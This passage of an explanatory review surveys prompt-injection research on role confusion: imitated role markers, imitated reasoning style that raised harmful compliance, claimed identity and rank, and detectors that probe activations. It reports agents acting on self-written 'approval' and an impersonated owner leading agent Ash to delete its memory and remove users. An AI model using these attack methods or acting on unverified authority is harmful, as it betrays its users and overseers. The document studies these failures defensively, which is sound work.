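To study how training might produce these methods, Edelman and colleagues built an artificial language in which user and tool messages draw their tokens from different probability distributions, D_user and D_tool. The content score of a token x is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule:

ℓ(x) = log [D_user(x) / D_tool(x)]

The researchers proved that a two-layer transformer can combine content and structure in one role score:

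z = Σⱼ αⱼ [(1 − w) Cⱼ + w rⱼ]

Here Cⱼ is the average content score of the tokens near position j. The value rⱼ is +1 if the token there is the word "user", −1 if it is "tool" and 0 otherwise. The attention weights αⱼ determine which positions count, and w sets the balance between content and structure. A positive z means "user" and a negative z means "tool". The parameter η sets how strongly a role word attracts attention when it follows an imitated marker. When η is 1, the word attracts as much attention as it would after a genuine marker, and when η is 0, the imitation adds nothing.

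Different settings, along with suitable attention weights, give three rules. The table shows whether each identifies a tool message correctly.

| Rule | Ordinary message | User-like content | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only (w = 0) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Any marker (w = 1, η = 1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genuine markers only (w = 1, η = 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

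Edelman and colleagues then trained small transformers in stages that resemble the training of a real model. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no separators and 10% used ordinary tokens to mark the messages. The second stage, instruction tuning, used conversations with genuine special tokens. In the last stage, adversarial training, half of the documents contained messages whose content resembled the wrong role, and the model had to respond according to the true role.

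After instruction tuning, the models behaved like the first row of the table. Adversarial training taught them to resist misleading content, but afterward they were fooled by imitated markers, which had not fooled them before. Injections that combined misleading content with imitated markers worked at every stage. The models' attention shifted accordingly from nearby content to the most recent role word at the apparent start of a message.

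The parameter η may explain this. The last two stages contained no imitated markers, so changing η would not have changed any predictions there, and nothing in those stages would have lowered it. In pretraining, ordinary tokens had marked the boundaries, which could have taught the model to rely on them. The proof shows that weights with these properties exist, but not that training finds them.

### Fine-tuning against one kind of imitation

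Edelman and colleagues checked part of this account on Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy to attribute messages correctly despite misleading content, and another to do so despite imitated markers. They tested both on tasks and injections that neither had seen in training. The table gives the share of correct attributions.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitated markers |
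|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle new examples of the kind of deception it had trained on, but barely improved on the other kind. A developer who tested only the kind used in training could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to rely on its genuine role tags.

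The experiment doesn't confirm the toy model's result that training against misleading content makes imitated markers more effective. Qwen had always failed on imitated markers, so it could not get worse. Each copy trained on only one kind of deception, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have taught the correct lookup or two separate defences. The score measures answers to a question about the source, not whether the model obeys.

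Other proposed remedies also need testing against imitated markers: gaps in the position numbers, role information added to every token, and separate input streams. Edelman and colleagues note that studies of these remedies reported better resistance to injections but did not include this attack.

### Comparing the known role with the model's own

The role assigned to each message is always available to the software that runs a model, and Edelman and colleagues use this in a detector. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token of a tool result and estimates whether the model represents that token as tool output. If the probe scores even one token as far enough from tool output, the detector flags the message. Because the detector uses the most suspicious token rather than an average, an attacker can't hide an injection in a long stretch of harmless text.

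The probe's training conversations contained only random tokens between genuine markers, so it couldn't learn from them that casual requests come from users. It still detected injections that relied on content alone. This suggests that the model represents a role similarly whether it infers the role from a marker or from style, which would fit Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion.

On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the detector caught more than 99% of held-out injections, better than probes trained directly on examples of injections. The researchers counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which is sensible for a detector of successful impersonation. The detector raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly one run in 700.

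The detector also flagged every injection that included the line about naming a tool, which had defeated direct questioning. That line targets the model's answers about its sources, but an attacker might instead search for text that changes the activations the detector reads. Running the detector also requires access to those activations, which a firm renting a closed model normally doesn't have.

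The detector's main limit is that it detects only impersonation. If the printing company's invoice contains an undisguised request to pay into a new account, the model may correctly represent the request as tool output and follow it anyway. The known role and the represented role would then agree, so the detector would not flag the request.

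## Writing style, declared speakers and the model's own turns

An outsider can imitate a role by writing the way that role writes, without typing anything that resembles a marker. A line in the invoice could have the same short, casual wording as Maya's requests. Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that models represent text that sounds like a role as belonging to that role, whatever its tag. On their account, this is why prompt injection works, since a model that attributes the line to Maya will give it her authority.

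### The same words in different tags

In the correctly tagged chat about tomatoes, the role probe scored gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at 85%. When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had learned only what tags do to neutral text and its scores should have collapsed. When they wrapped the whole chat in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% and its Userness was only 2%.

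To imitate what an agent faces, the researchers took the user messages from 200 real conversations, had each of four models write new replies to them, and wrapped each conversation in tool tags. The table gives average scores for the users' words.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
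| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in tool tags stayed between 76 and 88%, whereas it would be near 0% if tags alone determined the role. The models' own replies, placed in the same tool tags, scored 85 to 98% as assistant text.

The tool tags did lower Userness, by 3 to 12 points. They might have lowered it further in a realistic session, where each tool result directly follows its own tag. Here, one tag covered a whole conversation. A file can also contain a chat transcript, so a model that represented a passage as some user's words inside a file could score high on Userness without mistaking the passage for a message from its own user.

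Behavioural tests suggest that tags matter more than these scores imply. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded far more often with genuine markers than with the same characters as ordinary text. Ye and colleagues didn't test that model, but it could not have produced such a gap if it ignored its tags.

### Text that sounds like the model's reasoning

Under OpenAI's hierarchy, a model's reasoning has no authority to override anyone's instructions. In practice, the model relies on its reasoning, which would be pointless if the model rechecked every conclusion before acting. Ye and colleagues tested whether a model would rely on outside text in the same way if the text imitated the style of its reasoning.

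In one experiment, another language model wrote passages that sounded like the target's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was permissible. Each passage appeared in the user's message with the request, for 313 requests in all. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of the requests when they came alone or with standard jailbreaks. With the imitated reasoning, the models complied with about 60% on average, from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models. Similar passages hidden in web pages raised the rate at which agents tried to leak a secret file to between 56% and 70%, from 26% for gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% for the other models.

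The models don't seem to have weighed these passages as arguments. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, at 60% against 63%. Rewording the passages in ordinary prose while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues also changed one element of the style at a time:

| What the researchers changed | Reasoning score | Successful attacks |
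|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five such phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| The whole style | 20% | 10% |

The score and the success rate fall together almost throughout. The exact levels are less certain, because 61% and 10% are also the averages for all six models, and gpt-oss-20b alone exceeded 80% in the main test.

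Some of the cues were tiny, such as a missing space. The tokenizer of gpt-oss-20b has different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Reasoning starts directly after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. One common opening word strongly raised the reasoning score when the space was missing, but not when it was present. In the main test, the imitations scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, at 79% against 68%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the imitations contain the typical features more densely.

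Style clearly affected success here, because the researchers changed the style and tried to keep the content the same. It is harder to show that style had this effect by making the model mistake the text's role. Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% where the reasoning score was lowest to 90% where it was highest. But half of those attempts used the original passages and half used the reworded ones, so anything else that the rewording changed could produce the same rise. When Mogford's small replication compared passages of the same style, the score no longer predicted success.

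The attack might instead work because OpenAI trained several of these models to go through safety rules before answering. A passage that does this in the familiar style might prompt the usual next step, an answer, even if the model recognised the passage as the user's. However, the attack also succeeded 74 to 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, which come from three Chinese companies, so OpenAI's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

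### Declared speakers

A cruder way to claim a role is to name it. To test such claims, Ye and colleagues put a fixed command, an order to upload a secret file, inside 212 different wrappers. They varied the wrapper rather than the command because users have no single style to imitate, and because rewording the command could change how familiar it looked as an attack. Of the wrappers, 73 named a speaker in plain words, 109 copied or altered the message formats of chat models, and 30 gave no sign of a role. Each trial hid a wrapped command in one of ten Wikipedia pages, and gpt-oss-20b had to summarize the page.

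The wrappers affected how the model represented the command itself. Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of the set, but all of the top 5% when ranked by Userness.

Over the 1,000 trials, obedience rose with Userness from 2% to 70%. But wrappers that name the user could simply be better attacks for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that includes both Userness and the named speaker:

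log [p / (1 − p)] = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 A − 0.64 B

Here p is the probability that the agent obeys, and U is Userness as a fraction. A is 1 if the wrapper names the user and B is 1 if it names a tool; otherwise each is 0. An extra 10 points of Userness multiplies the odds of obedience by about 1.8, whichever speaker the wrapper names. So Userness helps predict obedience even when the declared speaker is known.

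The declaration also affected obedience separately from Userness. At a Userness of 30%, the equation gives a success rate of about 62% for a wrapper that names the user and 27% for one that names a tool. This gap weakens the argument that the wrapper works as an instrument, because the wrapper seems to affect obedience other than through Userness. Perhaps the probe measures the user role imperfectly. Or perhaps the model treats the declaration as true and obeys on that basis, without representing the command any differently.

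The experiment is strong evidence that an unsupported statement about who is speaking can change whether gpt-oss-20b obeys a command, but weaker evidence that the represented role causes the change. It covers only one model and one command, so the 70% rate may not apply to other agents.

### Resistance that still depends on style

The leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning, according to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, an extended account of their paper. They believe the models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than to identify reasoning by its tag.

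The account gives no measurements to support this. Even if it is right, the models still judge by style, only more strictly. They could accept a closer imitation, or treat genuine reasoning as suspect because its wording is unusual. Ye and colleagues add that developers read a model's reasoning to learn why it acted, and that the reasoning is less informative if the model no longer acts on it.

Such a defence depends on how well a model can recognise its own words. *Prefilling* is one way to test this. A developer writes part of the model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and the text gets a genuine assistant tag even though the model didn't write it.

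In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text favouring the other choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether anyone had inserted text, it detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never misidentified its own text as inserted.

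Style was a major cue for detection. Claude models flagged inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, and less often when the text imitated their own answers, a weakness one would expect of a defence based on style. But style had little consistent effect on whether the models returned to their usual choice, which depended mainly on whether the inserted text argued against that choice. So a model may drop an inserted conclusion because it conflicts with the model's usual choice, without detecting that the model didn't write the text.

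Other cues were accidental. In replayed coding sessions, some models claimed successful work as their own more often than failed work. Claude Opus 4.5 also pointed to hidden tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages. When the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned that a reply had been replaced, so a developer can't count on an agent to report altered text in its own turns.

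### Words the model did not mean to say

A model may have better evidence than style for whether it wrote a given text, because its activations reflect what it was about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by showing Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, asking which word came to mind, and forcing the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called the word an accident.

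Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a representation of the forced word to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation for having thought of it. The effect disappeared when Lindsey added the representation only after the forced reply. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, though many other models showed some.

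The forced word had an assistant tag in every condition, so the tag can't explain why the model disowned the word in one condition and accepted it in another. The model apparently compared the word with its earlier activations. An outsider can't edit those activations directly, so they are harder to forge than a writing style.

A model's activations depend on the tokens it receives, not on where those tokens came from, so a forced word leaves the same activations as the same word freely chosen. Comparing a word with the activations that preceded it can show whether the model would probably have said it, but not whether it did. A model could therefore reject as not its own an unlikely word that it had produced, and accept a forged one that suited the context. Earlier text also affects the activations, so an attacker who controls some of that text might be able to make a forged reply look intended.

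### Mistakes in the model's own turn

The assistant role can also affect how critically a model treats a statement. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 makes, followed by the wrong answer 3. The measure is how much less often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own turn:

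blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the placement makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average over 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. These models often had the knowledge to correct the error, since they corrected it when it was in the user's message.

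Tsui traces the difference to training data. Collections of example answers rarely show a model making a mistake and correcting it, while data from reasoning models contain many such corrections. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot on school mathematics fell from 97% to 35%. Models that reason before answering had a small or negative blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without training.

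Tsui also found causal evidence inside the models. Tsui measured the average difference in activations between errors in the model's turn and errors in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards the user side made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors in their own turns, while a random shift of the same size mostly did not. The difference was measured on one set of mathematics problems, but the shift also worked on others. This links a represented role to behaviour more closely than Ye and colleagues' evidence on prompt injection does, although the behaviour is error correction, not obedience.

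However, the two conditions differ in more than the speaker. The model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but has to continue from the error when it is in the model's own turn. Tsui points out that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the turn. The 64.5% also comes from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the rest.

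A similar leniency affects judgments of risk. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. In the coding tests, the effect was strongest when the model had in fact written the action, and it often disappeared when another model had written it. So the assistant tag alone doesn't explain the leniency, and something about the text or the model's commitment to it must matter too. If Maya's firm had the agent check its own payments, the check would probably be stricter in a new conversation than as a follow-up question.

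### When Claude took its own words for the user's

In 2026, users reported the opposite error, in which Claude wrote a message and then treated it as the user's. In January, Dwyer's *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026) described two cases in Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed them, wrote that they were all intentional and that the article should go online, and then published it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that Dwyer had given the instruction. In the second, Claude asked whether to continue a flight search and then answered its own question, thanking itself and promising to check the remaining routes by hand.

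*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) gives more examples. In one, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress to the project's history, then treated its own question as approval. *Edward James Young's Shortform*, on LessWrong, describes similar behaviour in Claude Code while it monitored training runs in a loop. Between checks, it wrote itself messages that began with the word "Human". Some contained instructions to monitor differently, which it followed.

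No attacker took part in any of this. It is dangerous because agents ask for permission in the same conversation they write in. Suppose Maya's agent asks whether to pay a €620 bill, writes "Yes, go ahead" in its own turn, and then mistakes that for her answer. It would break the firm's rule while appearing to follow it. Ye and colleagues cite such reports as a case of role confusion and warn that a model could manufacture its own approval this way.

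Dwyer at first suggested that the harness was labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. On that view, Claude was confident that Dwyer had given the order because the message carried the user's role tag. Anthropic did trace some forgetfulness and repetition in Claude Code to a harness bug that dropped the model's earlier reasoning from later requests, but those symptoms differ from attributing the model's own message to the user.

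A commenter in Young's thread thought that the role tags had somehow failed and that Claude had then continued the user's side of the conversation. This is a natural error for a language model, because its original training teaches it to continue any text, including a dialogue in which the user speaks next.

Reports from other software give some support to the view that the model is at fault. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported invented user messages while using Claude Opus 4.7, so Claude Code's harness can't be the only cause. Dwyer later added that people had seen similar errors with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, and that the errors seemed more common when a conversation was near its maximum length. A model losing track of roles could explain that pattern, but so could harnesses that shorten or rebuild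 long conversations.

The harness probably didn't write the messages, because small talk about flights that suits the conversation must have come from a language model. The dispute is therefore mainly about which role the text had when Claude read it again. If the harness had put it in a user message, Claude read the tag correctly and the harness was wrong. If the text was still in the assistant's turn, Claude misread its own words. Both could also be at fault if Claude produced the genuine marker for a user message and the harness failed to stop Claude there.

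Distinguishing these possibilities would require the raw input with its role tags, not just screenshots of the interface. The reports also don't show how common the error is, because people are more likely to notice it when the invented message permits something harmful. In one case from Young's thread, Claude acted on an invented approval until the user interrupted and denied having typed it. Claude then agreed that the message only appeared to be the user's and disregarded it.

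## Claimed identity and named rank

A line in the invoice can state who is speaking or who backs the request, without imitating Maya's style or a chat template's markers. Ye and colleagues did this with wrappers that named chat roles such as "user" and "tool". People more often name a person, a job title or a trustworthy source.

| Claim | Example | What it would establish if true |
|---|---|---|
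| Identity | "I am the owner of this firm" | Whose instruction it is |
| Rank | "The CEO requires payment today" | That somebody senior wants it |
| Credibility | "A verified source states that the bank details have changed" | That the statement is probably correct |

If the agent can't check any of these, the identity claim should not change the sender's authority. A claim in the invoice is still tool text with no authority, and a claim in Maya's own message leaves her with only the user authority she already had.

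The claim about rank is second-hand. If Maya says that the CEO wants the bill paid today, the agent has a request from Maya and a reason for it. If she passes on conflicting wishes from the CEO and an intern, the agent can sensibly guess that she would prefer it to follow the CEO's. If the invoice says that the CEO wants the bill paid today, the agent learns only what the file's author chose to write.

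The agent can reasonably change its beliefs in response to the credibility claim, depending on how often such statements are true and who could have written this one, but the claim doesn't entitle anyone to order a payment.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit on all such claims in mathematical form. Let Q₁ be the probability distribution of the text a model reads when a message comes from a tool, and Q₀ the distribution when it comes from a user. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the origin is

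P(error) = ½ × [1 − TV(Q₁, Q₀)]

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A writer who controls everything the model goes by can make the two identical, and the model can then do no better than a coin toss. Any extra trust that the model gives to tools also goes to this writer. The way out is evidence that the writer can't produce, such as a cryptographic tag that software checks outside the text.

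### The CEO, the journal and the majority

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of named rank with that of the system role. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in English or in French. In the role test, they put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task. In the social tests, they put both in a single user message and attributed them in a few words to a CEO and an intern, to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to 90% of experts and a minority.

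The table covers replies that satisfied exactly one of the two constraints. It gives the share that satisfied the one with the higher standing.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

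Every model's figures for the social framings are higher than its figure for the system role. Geng and colleagues conclude that these framings influence models more strongly than the system and user roles do. They suggest that models learn social hierarchies from the large amount of text in pretraining, but encounter the roles only later in training.

However, the columns have different neutral points. In the social tests, the researchers swapped both the order of the constraints and their attribution, so a model that ignored rank would score about 50%. Naming the CEO shifted Qwen-7B only 4 points from that baseline, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only the majority framing shifted all three models in the expected direction, by 12 to 28 points.

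In the role test, the system's constraint always came first and the user's constraint was always beside the task. The score of 14.4% could therefore reflect position as well as disregard for the role. Geng and colleagues report that order had little influence in the social tests, but those tests put both constraints in the same message. Laddha and colleagues found that order can have quite different effects across separate messages.

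The study also did not set the two kinds of authority against each other, for example by having the system message ask for English while the user wrote that the CEO requires French. The models that favoured the CEO did not break the instruction hierarchy, because both constraints came from the user. The tendency would become a security problem if a model responded the same way to a CEO named in a tool result, which Geng and colleagues did not test.

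*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the social tests on three open-weight models. With short prompts, the two Llama 3.1 models satisfied the higher-ranked constraint in 42–55% of replies, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 34–47%. With longer, more detailed prompts, the Llama figures rose to 51–61% and the Qwen figures fell to 31–37%. These are shares of all replies, including those that satisfied neither constraint, so they can't be compared with Geng's percentages or with 50%. The paper's figures for the system role match Geng's to the decimal, so they don't independently confirm that the role is weaker than rank.

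Zeng and colleagues' main contribution is a way to change which line a model follows without retraining it. Their method strengthens the model's stored internal representation of one line and weakens that of the conflicting line. When they used it against the higher-ranked line, the share of replies following that line fell to 8–23%. When they used it in favour of the system message, the models followed the system's constraint in 70–92% of replies. The method can strengthen either line, so its user has to know beforehand which one the model should follow.

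### How much should a "verified source" count?

Rank can also affect what a model takes to be true, and some deference is useful in this case. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models answered medical, legal and mathematical questions after reading that someone had endorsed one of the answers. A correct endorsement raised accuracy by almost nothing when it came from a first-year medical student and by up to 38 points when it came from a board-certified physician. When the endorsement was wrong, models changed their answers more often for more senior endorsers and became more confident in the error. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found that three small open-weight models also followed wrong medical hints more often as the endorser's stated rank rose. They traced this to a late layer, where the representation of the correct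 answer weakened with higher rank. Letting the models reason in writing only partly reversed the effect.

Whether a model should give way depends on its own confidence, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a model is choosing among four answers and gives A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 10%. A note reports that a source that is right 90% of the time chose B. Suppose also that this source, when it is wrong, picks one of the three wrong answers at random. The odds of B against A are then

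(0.10 × 0.90) : (0.80 × 0.10 ÷ 3) = 0.090 : 0.027

or about 3.4 to 1, and the model should switch to B. For a source that is right half the time, the odds are about 0.4 to 1, and the model should keep A.

But the figure of 90% is itself only text. Let h be the share of such notes that are honest, and suppose that whoever plants the others always names a wrong answer, chosen at random. The odds become

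(0.10 × 0.90h) : (0.80 × [0.10h + (1 − h)] ÷ 3)

These odds fall below even when h is less than about 81%. So if more than a fifth of such notes are planted, a model this sure of A should keep its answer, however reliable the note makes the source sound.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows the results.

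| Model | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The Claude and Gemma models moved in the direction the calculation supports, and the paper is right not to call that excessive deference. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own answers. Qwen's behavior is the hardest to defend, because the model followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one.

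In the trivia experiment that Laddha and colleagues cite, the note gave no figure at all. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked each question with no endorsement, with a "verified source" endorsing the right answer, and with the same source endorsing a wrong one. Their main measure counts only questions that a model answered correctly without the note, so ordinary ignorance doesn't inflate it. On a matched set of 1,024 questions, they also compared the source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and endorsed the same wrong answer. Five of the eight models show the range:

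| Model | Correct answers overturned by the source | Rise in wrong answers, source | Rise in wrong answers, user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

Of the eight models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its answers, although the researchers could parse only about 77% of them. The user's claimed expertise had no effect on Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4, but both still deferred to the source. Developers have trained models not to agree with users just to please them, but Kumar and Chopra argue that this training has done little to reduce deference to outside sources. Part of the gap between user and source may come from the wording, since the user was only "pretty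 sure" while the source was "verified". In the five open-weight models, hedged wording overturned the fewest answers and "verified" overturned the most.

Neither claim came with anything the model could check. The word "verified" probably affects the model because it usually accompanies correct information in ordinary text.

The source and the user also have partly separate effects inside the models. Kumar and Chopra computed the average difference in activations between prompts with and without each endorsement, then removed that component while the model ran. In Qwen3.5-27B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo-3.1-32B, removing the source's component cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user's cut it by at most 11. The effects overlapped more when the user was wrong. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source's component cut agreement with the user by 37 points, and removing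 the user's cut it by 34.

A stricter test left the prompt unchanged and shifted only the part of the activations that distinguishes a source from a user. This removed 55 to 61% of the gap between the two. So whether these three models accept a claim depends partly on who they represent as the speaker, and a few words of plain text are enough to set that representation.

Models seem to give even more weight to the channel a claim arrives through than to a description of its source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presented the same false claims as coming from users, neutral third parties, credible outside sources and a lookup tool. Credible sources swayed the models far more often than the user's belief did, and the lookup tool's official output was especially influential. A user can't easily fake a tool result, so some extra trust is reasonable, but it should not extend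 to whoever wrote the page that the tool found.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found in its main test that models barely distinguished good sources from bad ones. A sensible distrust of unverified attributions could explain this. If so, models should have become more discerning when the prompt said that the model had searched the web and verified what the source states. In the two models tested this way, on 2,000 items each, how far a claim moved the model still had no detectable relation to the quality of the named source.

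### The same evidence with a different source marker

A claim that an agent believes can change what it does, even if nobody gives it an order. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* with an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its context contains a trusted directory entry, an old address in memory and an outside note naming other recipients. An ordinary benchmark records a success if the agent picks the right address, but it can't show whether the agent would have used the outside note if the directory entry had been missing.

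Liao and colleagues decide separately for each part of an action which evidence may determine it. An old address for Alice, for instance, conflicts with the choice of recipient but not with the decision to send an email. In 450 such tasks, they added one statement to a context that already contained enough trusted evidence to determine the right action. They kept the statement's wording and position fixed and changed only a marker in front of it, which called the source either trusted and current or untrusted and external.

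Changing the marker changed the models' actions in 5.4% of cases when the statement supported a wrong action, and in 1.7% when it supported the right one. These effects are small, which is unsurprising because the context still contained good evidence. The models' internal preferences shifted more. On the researchers' log-odds measure, a statement supporting a wrong action lowered support for the right action by 2.08 when marked trusted and by 1.10 when marked untrusted. The untrusted marker therefore removed slightly less than half of the statement's influence, although under the policy in these tasks untrusted statements should have had none.

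In a further test, the researchers removed one piece of trusted evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent was right with all the evidence, wrong without the trusted piece, and right again once they also removed the competing unauthorised evidence. This weakness can go unnoticed until trusted evidence is missing, for example because a directory lookup fails. The researchers built the tasks to contain competing evidence, so these rates don't indicate how often this happens in practice. The consensus of three outside annotators also matched only 79% of the team's labels on a sample, which shows how hard it can be to specify what each source may decide.

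The marker was ordinary text, so an outsider could get the same response by writing "trusted" in front of a false address.

### An owner's name in a new channel

The most direct way to gain authority over an agent is to claim to be someone who has it, and *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this worked. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break several agents that had email accounts, persistent files and command-line access. People talked to the agents on Discord, a chat service where anyone can change their display name but every account keeps a permanent ID number. One agent, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

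A researcher who was not the owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account ID had not changed and refused again.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. Ash accepted the researcher as Chris, apparently because of the display name and familiar tone, and began preparing to shut the system down. On the researcher's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. The researcher was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

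Ash could see account IDs, which are reliable evidence because Discord doesn't let a person type a different one. But in the first channel, Ash seems to have noticed a mismatch between an ID it had just seen and a new name, which doesn't require knowing Chris's real ID. In the second channel, it had nothing to compare. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can make the comparison in every channel. They add that this remedy is specific to Discord, and that an agent working across many services may not find a stable ID in each. Even on Discord, the agent still has to remember to compare IDs, whereas a permission check outside the model would not depend on its memory.

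This is one success against one agent, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before someone changed channels. The case shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. In another case in the study, a researcher sent an agent more than 14 variations of invented configuration commands and tags announcing an administrator's override. The agent rejected them all, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Those requests were also plainly harmful, so the agent may have reacted to their content as much as to the tags.

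False authority can outlast the conversation in which an agent accepted it. In a third case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in memory, but the non-owner could still edit the document and later added holidays with special rules and a list of banned members. When asked to apply them, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. Ash's memory now pointed to the document as a source of rules, so no one had to impersonate Chris. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

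### Checks that verify nothing

A model that doubts an identity claim may ask for proof. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that invent their own verification procedures. Such a procedure is useless unless the model has something to check the answer against. Suppose Maya's agent asks an unknown sender for an employee number but has no list of employee numbers. An impostor can supply a plausible number as easily as Maya can, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should leave the agent as doubtful as before.

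The invented check may even do harm, because a question, an answer and a thank-you make it look as if the sender proved who they were. The agent could then treat the sender's identity as settled in later turns, or save it to memory as settled. An agent without a secret or a record to check against would do better to say that it can't confirm the claim and send the person to a channel that can.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to trust it more than operators or users, but to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. The company explains that it doesn't normally step into conversations, which makes a message claiming to be from Anthropic less likely to be genuine, even before Claude considers what it asks for.

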